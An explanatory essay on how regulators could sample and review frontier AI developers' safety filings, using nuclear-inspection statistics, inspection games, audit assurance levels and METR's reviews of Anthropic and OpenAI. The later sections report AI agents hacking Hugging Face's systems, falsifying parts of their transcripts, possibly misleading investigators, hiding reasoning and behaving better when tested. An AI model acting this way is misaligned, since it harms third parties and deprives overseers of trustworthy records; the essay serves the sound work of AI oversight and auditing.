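With 40 filings (N), 4 of them deficient (D), and 10 reviewed (n), the chance of finding at least one deficient filing is 70 per cent. To raise the chance to 95 per cent, the reviewer has to check 21 filings, just over half. If only one filing is deficient, ten reviews give a 25 per cent chance of finding it, and reaching 95 per cent takes 38 reviews.

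Statisticians call this sampling without replacement, because the reviewer does not check the same filing twice. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a study of how to inspect satellites for nuclear warheads, uses the same calculation and notes that most verification regimes rely on some form of random sampling.

The formula also shows how little a clean sample proves. Suppose the reviewer checks ten of the 40 filings and finds nothing wrong. If ten filings were deficient, the sample would miss them all less than 4 per cent of the time, so the authority can be fairly confident that the true number is below ten. But if nine were deficient, the sample would miss all nine slightly more than 5 per cent of the time, so by the usual 95 per cent standard the authority can't rule out that more than a fifth of the filings are deficient.

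A reviewer can use the same method inside one long filing. Suppose a transparency report contains 200 claims that someone could check against records, such as the date of a test or the version of the model, and four of them are false. Checking 30 claims gives the reviewer a 48 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four. The reviewer would have to check 105 to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

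| Sampled from | Deficient or false | Number checked | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 filings | 4 | 10 | 70% |
| 40 filings | 4 | 21 | 96% |
| 40 filings | 1 | 10 | 25% |
| 200 claims | 4 | 30 | 48% |
| 200 claims | 4 | 105 | 95% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a flaw, the reviewer must check just over half of the filings or just over half of the claims, although there are five times as many claims. The share to check depends mainly on the number of flaws, and hardly at all on the total number of filings or claims.

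### A shortcut from nuclear inspection

An authority planning its reviews needs to calculate how many checks it must pay for to reach the chance of detection it wants. The exact formula is awkward for this, but considering the false claims one at a time gives a simple approximation.

The first false claim escapes if it is among the N − n claims that the reviewer skips, which has a chance of 1 − n/N. If it does escape, the second one escapes with a chance of 1 − n/(N − 1), because one of the skipped places has gone. The pattern continues to the last false claim, whose chance is 1 − n/(N − D + 1). Multiplying these D numbers gives the exact chance of missing everything. Since they are nearly equal, one can replace each denominator with the average of them all, N − (D − 1)/2:

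chance of missing everything ≈ (1 − n / (N − (D − 1)/2))^D

If c is the desired chance of detection, the chance of missing everything must equal 1 − c. Solving for n gives:

n ≈ (1 − (1 − c)^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2)

For the 200 claims, with c = 0.95 and D = 4, the first bracket is 0.527 and the second is 198.5. Their product is 104.6, which rounds up to 105. For the 40 filings the result is 20.3, which rounds up to 21. Both agree with the exact formula.

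Nuclear inspectors use this approximation to check that nobody has diverted material from peaceful uses to weapons. A technical manual from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 1982) sets it out, with D as the number of items whose records a diverter would have to falsify to hide the loss of a given amount. In one example, a fuel plant has 12,000 items that contain 20 kilograms of uranium each. Hiding the loss of 1,500 kilograms would take 75 falsified items, and the inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of noticing it. A still simpler version of the formula, which leaves out the (D − 1)/2, gives a sample of 470 items, about 4 per cent of the total. In another example, 8 kilograms of plutonium could be missing from 360 items of 0.375 kilograms each, and the inspectors have to check 48.

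Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, compared the IAEA's approximate formula with the exact one and found that the exact one never saved more than three samples in any case relevant to safeguards. The inspectors' assumption that all items in a group contain the same amount of material is less sound. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, wrote that this is generally untrue to some extent, and showed how to adjust the sample. AI filings differ from each other far more than drums of uranium do. A count of deficiencies is not much use if it treats a wrong contact address the same as a false test result.

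Nuclear inspectors can use small samples because anyone diverting material has to falsify many records. A developer may need only one false sentence, such as a claim that a model stayed below the threshold for help with biological weapons. If that is the only false claim among 200, a reviewer has to check 190 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Random sampling is therefore much better at finding widespread carelessness than at finding one important lie.

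However, a developer would gain little by spreading false claims across different parts of a report. The IAEA manual divides a plant's material into seven groups and sets each group's sample so that inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of noticing if the whole missing amount came from that group. In one of the manual's three examples of a theft split between groups, a diverter who took 600 kilograms from each of two groups and smaller amounts from three others would have a 30 per cent chance of escaping notice in each of the two main groups, but only about a 4 per cent chance of escaping in all five. An authority could likewise sample claims about biology, cybersecurity and governance separately, at the same rate, without making it easier for a developer to escape notice by spreading false claims across them.

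The authority also has to decide what chance of detection justifies the cost of the reviews. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists three common levels, 20, 50 and 90 per cent. For 40 filings of which four are deficient, these would require 3, 7 and 17 reviews respectively. The glossary separates the chance of *selecting* a defective item from the chance of *identifying* it as defective. Detection requires both, so the chance of detection will be lower than these levels if reviewers overlook flaws.

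### Random, risk-weighted and complaint-driven selection

An authority can also select filings without giving each an equal chance. In *risk-weighted* selection, it more often examines filings where a flaw is more likely or would do more harm. In *complaint-driven* selection, it examines a filing when an employee, a journalist or another company gives it reason to suspect a problem.

The IAEA's sample sizes are already weighted in this way. In the manual's example, inspectors check about one in 26 items containing 20 kilograms of uranium, but only about one in 100 containing 5 kilograms, because a diverter would need four times as many of the lighter ones. The IAEA also calculated the samples using game theory, assuming that the diverter picks the plan least likely to be noticed and that the inspectors then choose the samples that work best against that plan. The results were nearly the same,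 479 items instead of 470 in the largest case. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) describes a similar proposal for security checks, in which inspectors vary people's chances of inspection to minimise the chance that a terrorist gets through.

An authority sampling AI filings might give more weight to claims that a release decision depended on, models with new capabilities, and developers whose past filings were deficient. It would have to rely on its own judgment of what is risky, because false claims can't be measured the way inspectors weigh uranium. If that judgment is wrong or out of date, the authority will keep checking the wrong things.

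A complaint can lead the authority to a false claim that a random draw would probably miss. California's system depends largely on such complaints. But complaints come only from people who know that something is wrong and are willing to report it. A company where few people see the test results will produce few complaints, however bad its filings are. Complaints also can't show how common deficient filings are. If an authority receives 40 filings, reviews ten because of complaints and finds eight deficient, it has learned almost nothing about the other 30.

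### Why some of the selection should stay random

A small game shows what happens when a developer can predict which area the authority will check. Suppose a developer is considering careless testing in either biology or cybersecurity, and would then have to misdescribe that testing in its report. Careless testing saves two units of effort in biology and one in cybersecurity. The authority has time to check only one area. If it checks the one with the misleading claim, the developer has to redo the tests and saves nothing.

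| Developer's saving | Weak claim about biology | Weak claim about cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Authority checks biology | 0 | 1 |
| Authority checks cybersecurity | 2 | 0 |

If the authority always checks biology because the stakes are higher, the developer cuts corners on cybersecurity and saves 1 every time. If the authority alternates between the two in a known order, the developer cuts corners on whichever area is not due for a check. Tossing a coin is also imperfect, because the developer then cuts corners on biology and saves 2 half of the time, or 1 on average.

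The authority does best by choosing at random which area to check, with a two-thirds chance of biology and a one-third chance of cybersecurity. A weak claim then saves the developer an average of 2 × 1/3 in biology or 1 × 2/3 in cybersecurity. Both come to 0.67, and any other odds would let the developer save more in one of the two areas. The authority should therefore check more often where the stakes are higher, but leave no area that a developer knows will go unchecked. A fine for a false claim would reduce the developer's expected gain further.

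von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, explains why neither side can settle on a fixed choice in such a game. The inspector would rather not spend an inspection on someone who is obeying the rules, and the other side would rather obey only when an inspection is coming, so each has a reason to change its plan as soon as it can guess the other's. The inspector can do better still by committing to the odds in advance, which game theorists call *inspector leadership*. In von Stengel's model, the other side then obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. An authority could therefore publish the odds of a review without weakening the system, as long as it kept the result of each draw secret.

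The words "as long as any inspections remain" matter because a developer that counts its reviews knows when none remain. Suppose an authority will review exactly one of a developer's four quarterly summaries each year. If the developer would lose as much by being caught as it would gain from one undetected false summary, von Stengel's formula gives a one-in-five chance of review in each of the first three quarters and a two-in-five chance in the last. The developer could file honestly until the review had taken place, then file a false summary in a later quarter at no risk. It would have that opportunity in 60 per cent of years. The authority can close this gap by making a separate draw each quarter with a one-in-four chance of review. That still averages one review a year, but a developer that has just had one faces the same odds next quarter. The authority's workload would be uneven, with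 no reviews in some years and several in others.

Reviewers' expertise also limits what an authority can sample. *Audit Games* (Blocki and colleagues, 2013) models an auditor who can check only one of several targets and commits to a probability of checking each, while outsiders such as investigative journalists discover some of the violations the auditor misses. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors, some of whom lack the expertise or authority to check particular targets. An AI regulator could realistically have no reviewer who understands tests for cyberattacks. It then couldn't usefully include those tests in its sample, and developers would probably know.

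Developers should also have to commit to their evidence before they learn which claims the authority has sampled. The IAEA does something similar at plants that make nuclear fuel. Operators send the agency their operating data in near real time, as "mailbox declarations", and inspectors then arrive on random dates at short notice. When an AI developer files its report, it could deposit its test logs or a digital fingerprint of them that would reveal later changes. It could not then alter the records undetected after the authority picked a claim.

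An authority would probably combine all three methods. If it had time for ten reviews, it could use seven for complaints and high-risk filings and draw the other three at random from the remaining 33 filings, each of which would have a 9 per cent chance of review. The random reviews would also test the authority's judgement, because if they found deficient filings as often as the risk-weighted reviews did, its weights would be no better than chance.

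### When there are only a few developers

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 12 companies had published a safety framework by May 2025. Sampling so few frameworks makes little sense. If one of the 12 is deficient and the authority reads three at random, it has a 75 per cent chance of missing the deficient one. A few competent people could read all 12, and a developer could then hardly complain of being singled out.

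Sampling is useful for checking the claims within filings and the records behind them. An authority could read every framework and transparency report, list the claims that can be checked, and ask developers for the evidence behind a sample of them. The IAEA has two-stage plans of this kind for items packed inside containers. It also has follow-up plans that set an additional sample when inspectors find a defect. An authority could likewise check many more claims in any filing where it found a false one.

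Records are a better source than claims because there are more of them and the developer does not choose them for publication. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of AI companies today rely on public information, which rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld bad results. Suppose a developer ran 5,000 tests on a model and left 100 alarming results out of its report. Checking the report's claims would not reveal the omitted results, but a reviewer who checked about 150 tests drawn at random from the full log, or 3 per cent of the total, would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

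This works only if the log is complete and the reviewer can see all of it, because a developer that chooses which part to hand over is also choosing the sample.

### Incidents that nobody filed

A reviewer can sample only reports that have been filed. If a developer loses control of a model and files no incident report, the authority could find nothing wrong even if it reviewed every filing it has received.

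The IAEA had this problem with nuclear material. Its inspectors concentrated on the material and locations that states had declared. Then the agency found undeclared material and activities at undeclared locations in some states that had agreed to full inspection. In 1993 it began developing ways to verify that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. This work led in 1997 to a model agreement giving the agency additional legal powers.

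A reviewer can check whether a filing is true by looking for records that support it, but to check whether a filing is missing, the reviewer has to start with other evidence of what happened and look for the matching filing. Financial auditors test for completeness in the same way, tracing invoices to the accounts to look for transactions that a company left out.

A reviewer should start with the developer's own logs. Security alerts and records of who copied model weights or what a model did inside the company may all reveal an incident that staff failed to recognise or decided not to report. The reviewer should choose dates or systems at random so that the developer can't steer the search towards uneventful ones. The logs have to cover models that the company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should include such use because a model can cause harm without reaching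 the public.

How long the evidence lasts matters as much as how often a reviewer visits. The IAEA uses both to calculate the chance that an inspection can catch an event. Suppose a company deletes its logs after 30 days and a reviewer visits on one random day each year. There is about an 8 per cent chance that the visit falls while evidence of a particular incident still exists. With the same number of visits, requiring the company to keep the logs for 180 days would raise that chance to nearly half.

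Staff may know about incidents that never reached a log, or know that someone deleted a log. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior managers, but warn that employees may also censor themselves. Reviewers would do better to choose their own interviewees and speak to them without a manager present.

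The developer has the least control over evidence from outside the company. A cloud provider may notice unusual computing activity, and the victim of a cyberattack may have its own records. The owner of the Australian government website that an OpenAI model hacked presumably had such records. An authority can compare the incidents it learns about this way with the reports it has received. If it learns of five reportable incidents but has reports for only three, there are probably others that no one has told it about.

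## What a reviewer does with a filing

Once the authority has chosen a filing, the reviewer must check whether its claims are true and whether anything is missing. Some of this work requires only public documents. The rest requires test records, access to the model and conversations with staff, all of which the developer controls.

No frontier AI law appears to set out every step of a review, so the steps below come from published proposals and from reviews that companies have volunteered for. In the fictional filing used here, a large developer releases a model in late May and publishes a transparency report with three claims about biological weapons. The first is that the model correctly answered an average of 61 per cent of 400 expert-level biology questions over five runs, which is below the company's danger threshold of 70 per cent. The second is that an outside laboratory reviewed the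 tests, and the third is that the company's safety committee saw the results before approving the release.

### From the statute's list to the public summary

The reviewer first checks whether the report includes everything the statute requires, which in California includes the results of catastrophic risk assessments. This check can find omissions but not false numbers. This developer gives results for biology and cyberattacks, but on loss of control it writes only that it carried out an assessment. The reviewer can find that omission in an afternoon with the statute and the published report. If the developer has redacted passages, the reviewer also needs the full text, because the missing result may be in a redacted passage.

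The reviewer then compares the report with the developer's safety framework, including earlier versions. The current framework sets the threshold at 70 per cent, but until March it was 60 per cent, which the new model would have crossed. If the developer published and justified the change within SB 53's 30-day limit, it relaxed its standard lawfully and publicly. If it didn't, the reviewer has found a violation that nobody could have spotted from the transparency report and the current framework alone.

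Loose wording makes this comparison harder. Homewood and colleagues suggest translating a framework into a list of *controls*, specific measures that a reviewer can check are in place. "We test models thoroughly before release" might become "a dated record of every biology test exists for each released version". Skipping this step saves time, but the reviewer then has to decide what "thoroughly" means after seeing what the developer did, and the developer can dispute that decision.

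The reviewer checks the 61 per cent by tracing it to the test logs. The developer has to hand over complete logs with dates, settings and model versions. They contain eight runs of the biology test, but the report included only five, which scored between 58 and 64 per cent. The other three scored 71, 73 and 75 per cent, all above the threshold, and including them raises the average to 65.5 per cent. The developer calculated its published figure correctly but left out the results that would have worried readers most. By tracing figures to the logs, a reviewer can catch selective reporting, copying errors and tests of an earlier version of the model. The reviewer can't catch a run that staff never logged, or a log that someone rewrote before the review, this way.

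Repeating the test gives the reviewer evidence that does not depend on the developer's records. The reviewer needs to query the released version of the model, with and without the filters that block dangerous answers. Brundage and colleagues recommend testing in a secure environment where the developer can't observe the tests, since it could otherwise prepare later models for them. They also suggest comparing statistical signatures of the model under review and the one customers use, to confirm that the two models are the same.

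Suppose the reviewer writes 400 new questions of similar difficulty and the model answers 72 per cent correctly. If a model has a 61 per cent chance of getting each question right, the standard error of its score is √(0.61 × 0.39 / 400), or 2.4 percentage points. Two such scores will differ by less than about 7 points 95 per cent of the time, so a gap of 11 points needs an explanation. The developer may have tested a different version, made little effort to draw out what the model knows, or invented its figures. The new questions may also be easier than the reviewer thinks.

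Interviews can help explain the gap. The reviewer speaks separately to the engineer who ran the tests, the person who wrote the report and a member of the safety committee, and asks each what happened and when. Suppose the minutes list the test results among the committee's papers for Wednesday, but the engineer remembers sending them on Thursday. The reviewer can check the engineer's email and may find that the third claim is false. Interviews are useful for finding differences between a company's written procedures and what its staff do. They are weaker evidence on technical facts, because people forget details or repeat what colleagues told them.

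Before the reviewer finalises the findings, the developer can reply. It might say that the three missing runs used a faulty file that contained the answers to the questions. If the file's history supports this, the reviewer drops the finding of selective reporting. If someone created the file a week after the runs, the explanation is another false statement. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors but not to influence the conclusions. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the reviewer to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

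Finally, the reviewer writes a confidential report for the authority and a summary for the public. The confidential report can quote the logs and describe the tests. The summary needs to include at least the review's scope, the reviewer's access, the conclusions and how much confidence they deserve. Those details also make it harder for a developer to exaggerate what the review established. In the example, the reviewer could ask the outside laboratory for its contract and learn that the laboratory had spent two days reading a summary of the tests.

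Illinois's yearly audits, due to start in 2028, may involve fewer of these steps because they concern procedure. In the example, they would cover the missing result and any failure to publish the threshold change, but an auditor could probably finish without testing the model.

### How much the reviewer takes on trust

Few reviews will include every step, so readers need to know how strong a conclusion each one can support. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the reviewer gets more time and access and relies less on the company's word. Their cost estimates are rough, as they acknowledge.

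| Level | Time and access | What the reviewer takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of logs, safety documents, decision records and interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the reviewer | $1 million or more |
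| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, training data and relevant internal messages, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice and several independent teams | That nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the system's designers | Several million dollars a year |

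At AAL-1, a reviewer can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. In the example, the reviewer would probably notice the missing result and might obtain the 72 per cent score, but would accept the developer's account of the committee meeting.

An AAL-2 reviewer relies mainly on direct evidence. The reviewer reproduces a sample of the company's tests and reads its release records, which can reveal carelessness and cherry-picked results, including the three missing runs. The reviewer could still miss a secret training run or a sustained fraud.

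At AAL-3, auditors review major decisions as the company makes them and track its use of computing power to look for undisclosed training runs. Brundage and colleagues say that someone other than the company must pay for audits at this level. They expect AAL-3 to catch most concealment, but not a conspiracy that has compromised the monitoring system.

AAL-4 is modeled on arms control, where each side assumes the other will cheat if it can. Auditors would test computer hardware for tampering, and employees could earn rewards for disclosing hidden computing capacity. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need this level of assurance to verify an agreement on AI safety.

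In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

Because of these limits, a government that sets fines for deliberate falsehoods but pays only for AAL-1 reviews will mostly catch careless companies. Better reviews would cost more, though not much by this industry's standards. If reviewing a filing cost as much as an AAL-1 audit, checking ten of the 40 filings in the earlier sampling example would cost $3 million to $6 million a year, and checking all 40 would cost $12 million to $24 million. Auditing six developers at AAL-2 would cost at least $6 million.

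Readers can also draw too much from a correct review, which Brundage and colleagues call an *abstraction error*. A reviewer might find a company's best-known model well protected while staff use a riskier one internally. Or the company might connect the model to new tools a week after the review, so that a finding that was true when made becomes misleading. Brundage and colleagues therefore want reviewers to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change.

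### Small and large compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues address the narrower problem of how a company that volunteers for a compliance review might organise it. They suggest three options for each of the main choices.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four accounting firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and specialists in the relevant risks |
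| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, with staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical |
| Standard | The framework as written | A short list of controls | A full list of controls |
| Disclosure | Public acknowledgement that a review took place | Overall result for the public; summary report for key stakeholders | Summary report for the public; detailed results for key stakeholders |
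| Response to non-compliance | No delay to any decision | Delay to some decisions until the company complies in a few key areas | Delay to some decisions until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A reviewer can use four kinds of evidence. *Structural* evidence, such as the organisation chart and public policies, concerns how a company intends to govern itself. *Procedural* evidence, such as internal reports, concerns how it carries out those intentions. *Operational* evidence comes from interviews and other enquiries into whether staff follow the procedures, and *technical* evidence comes from the models, code and monitoring systems.

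In the example, a minimalist reviewer could find the missing result and the changed threshold, but not the missing runs, because the reviewer would not have the logs. The public would learn only that a review had taken place. That could do more harm than no review, since people may assume that a large accounting firm checked the tests. The more ambitious option adds staff interviews, but only the comprehensive option gives reviewers routine access to technical evidence.

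Homewood and colleagues designed these options for companies that can refuse to take part, so a less demanding version may be the only one some companies will accept. A legislature that can compel companies to cooperate has less reason to settle for it.

### A weak framework, faithfully followed

A compliance audit and an adequacy review can both use all the steps above and still reach opposite conclusions about the same company. A second fictional developer has a framework that requires one test for biological risk, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions. A model counts as dangerous only if it scores above 95 per cent. Biologists with doctorates average 70 per cent. The new model scores 90 per cent, and the developer publishes the result accurately and releases the model without special safeguards.

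A developer passes a compliance audit if the reviewer confirms that the developer ran the test on the right version, recorded the score correctly and applied the published threshold.

In an adequacy review, the reviewer asks why the developer treats a model that outscores most experts as safe. Multiple-choice questions may be a poor measure of whether the model could help someone carry out a laboratory procedure, and the developer did not test the model with better instructions or tools. The reviewer would probably find the safeguards inadequate, even though the developer kept every promise it made.

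A developer can also fail a compliance audit but pass an adequacy review. Suppose a third developer promises to have three outside laboratories test each model but hires only two. It fails the audit, but if both laboratories do excellent work and the company adds strong safeguards in response, it could pass the review. If governments require only compliance audits, a developer that promises more has more ways to fail, so it may decide to promise less.

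Compliance findings are easier to defend, however, because a company can hardly dispute that a test record is missing. If a reviewer judges its threshold inadequate, the company can find a respectable expert who thinks the threshold was reasonable. Fining a company on the basis of an adequacy review is therefore riskier for a government, especially if the law never defined "adequate".

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

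METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR's staff asked whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions about risk. Government reviewers would also have to answer that question about many filings. METR's reviews are neither compliance audits nor full adequacy reviews.

Anthropic wrote the earliest of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for duties it might later take on under its own safety policy. The report concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR a draft on 20 August 2025 and asked for public comments on the argument and on the passages it planned to redact. METR finished its review about ten weeks later.

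According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers received the unredacted report, an internal Anthropic review of it, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that the model had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. They also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions their assessment would depend on, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability.

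One answer on the checklist turned out to be doubtful. Anthropic had stated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A model under such pressure may learn to leave suspicious reasoning out of that text, which Anthropic relied on to detect bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. There is no sign that anyone had lied, and staff had believed the original answer.

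METR also wanted to compare the checklist with the accounts of employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic advertised internally for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies, but one employee can't confirm much about a large company. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer models.

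An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. After Anthropic revised its report and answered questions, three significant and nine minor issues remained, some of them new. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic was too confident that it would notice a model hiding its reasoning.

The next review was faster. Anthropic sent METR a report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, received a draft review two weeks later and revised the report by 3 March. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the company shared the redacted passages and answered more than two dozen questions. METR wrote separate reviews of the original and revised versions, so readers can see which objections Anthropic dealt with. METR dropped two significant and six minor issues from the second review.

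One of METR's objections concerned a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The company reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. In a longer document that Anthropic had published about the model, METR found that three of the 16 had originally thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers to no after someone at Anthropic followed up, which METR thought might have put them under pressure. Checking the reported figure alone would not have revealed this, because zero was the correct count of the final answers.

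METR's main objections were that the model might behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, and that the company had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

In May, METR (2026) was more critical of another Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate. It objected to the size and wording of a staff survey and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the company on that evidence alone, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it. A regulator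 that checked only whether the filing's conclusion was right would have missed the problems with its evidence.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what had happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

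Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They accepted no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their own estimate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

The two sides had agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. The questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and plans to prevent a recurrence. The investigators gave an independent account of part of the incident. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. According to OpenAI (2026), CrowdStrike's task was to help validate the company's understanding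 of what the models had done in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks, and of the impact on others.

The investigators' biggest difficulty was getting complete records. OpenAI first searched for signs of the intrusion and gave them about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. During their second visit, the investigators estimated that these covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at about 30 per cent. It then invited them back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, including some they already had, which it found with a simple search similar to one they had proposed.

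To test whether the new dataset was complete, the investigators drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to identify the agent that wrote each one. They succeeded in 99 cases, according to an appendix published by Redwood Research. If 5 per cent of all messages had come from agents missing from the dataset, a sample of 100 would contain one or none of those messages less than 4 per cent of the time. The investigators could therefore be fairly confident that the dataset included the agents responsible for more than 95 per cent of the messages, although some of those agents' transcripts had gaps.

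Even complete records were not entirely reliable. METR estimated that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The falsifications it found were obvious tests. It saw no sign of larger ones but could not rule them out. An AI company's logs may therefore mislead a reviewer even if no employee has altered them.

The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR could not rule out that its analysis agents had deliberately misled the investigators. It doubted that a team could have done a similar investigation in the same time without AI, but future reviewers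 might at least use a model from a different company.

The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but could not search the company's systems themselves or query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. METR believes that a thorough investigation requires running every model involved and trying to reproduce its behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An authority investigating an incident would therefore need a secure place to run the model, and would need the company to preserve it, even when locking it away is a sensible precaution.

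### Who controls the redactions

Reviewers need to see information that could harm a company or the public if it leaked. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend vetting reviewers, recording which files they open, and having them read the most sensitive documents in supervised rooms.

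The public summary needs redactions for the same reason, but a company can also use them to hide embarrassing findings. To address this, METR read the redacted passages and reported publicly on whether the company's reasons were sound and whether the hidden material affected METR's own disagreements. In the 2025 review, it found the redactions justified and persuaded Anthropic to add a summary of one important point. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic redacted five passages, four of them to protect intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained only commercially sensitive information, and thought the company could publish part of another passage with little harm.

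Anthropic also had some control over what METR published. It checked the 2025 review for confidential information and made no changes. For the Opus 4.6 review, it had a general right to veto publication, and METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how the model was trained. METR wants to limit such checks to redactions in future.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the Hugging Face report except a general description of its scope and terms. METR kept the right to tell readers if OpenAI had removed anything important to its conclusions, and reported that OpenAI had not done so except where the text said otherwise. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response. They acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their decisions about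 drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

A contracted reviewer would not depend on the company for its next invitation. The company could request redactions and give reasons, but the authority would have the full report and decide which requests to accept. The authority could also publish reviews that a company would rather suppress. If companies can veto publication, the public sees only the reviews they are willing to release, and nobody can use those to estimate how often filings are deficient.

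## How limited expertise makes reviews unreliable

Access to a developer's records helps only a reviewer who understands them. One who doesn't may overlook evidence in the logs that a claim is false, or accuse a company whose filing is correct. The sampling calculations above omit this problem because they assume that the reviewer recognises every deficient filing in the sample.

### Missed deficiencies and false alarms

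*Sensitivity* is the share of deficient filings that a reviewer recognises as deficient. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound filings that the reviewer marks as deficient. The following examples use assumed values for hypothetical reviewers to show how these errors work.

In the earlier example, four of 40 filings are deficient and a reviewer checks ten at random. A perfect reviewer has a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one deficient filing. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.5 has a 50 per cent chance of missing each deficient filing in the sample. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing every deficient filing in the sample is 50 per cent when there is one, 25 per cent when there are two, and so on.

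| Deficient filings in the sample | Chance of drawing that many | Chance of missing them all | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 100% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 44.4% | 50% | 22.2% |
| 2 | 21.4% | 25% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 6.25% | 0.0% |

The last column adds up to 58 per cent, so the chance of finding at least one deficient filing falls from 70 to 42 per cent.

The authority could compensate by reviewing more filings, but it would need 21 reviews instead of ten to get back to a 70 per cent chance of catching at least one deficient filing. It could never reach 95 per cent. Checking all 40 filings would raise the chance only to 94 per cent, because the reviewer would still have a one-in-16 chance of missing all four deficient ones.

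False alarms can also make most of a reviewer's flags wrong. In a sample of one deficient filing and nine sound ones, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a false alarm rate of 0.1 will flag an average of 0.5 deficient filings and 0.9 sound ones, so only about 36 per cent of the flags will be correct. A much larger share of a more skilled reviewer's flags would be correct.

| Sample of one deficient and nine sound filings | Less skilled reviewer | More skilled reviewer |
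|---|---|---|
| Assumed sensitivity | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Assumed false alarm rate | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Expected correct flags | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Expected false alarms | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Share of expected flags that are right | 36% | 83% |
| Chance of at least one false alarm | 61% | 17% |
| Share of passed filings that are deficient | 6% | 1% |

The less skilled reviewer's approval provides little assurance. A filing in the sample has a 10 per cent chance of being deficient before review and still has about a 6 per cent chance after passing.

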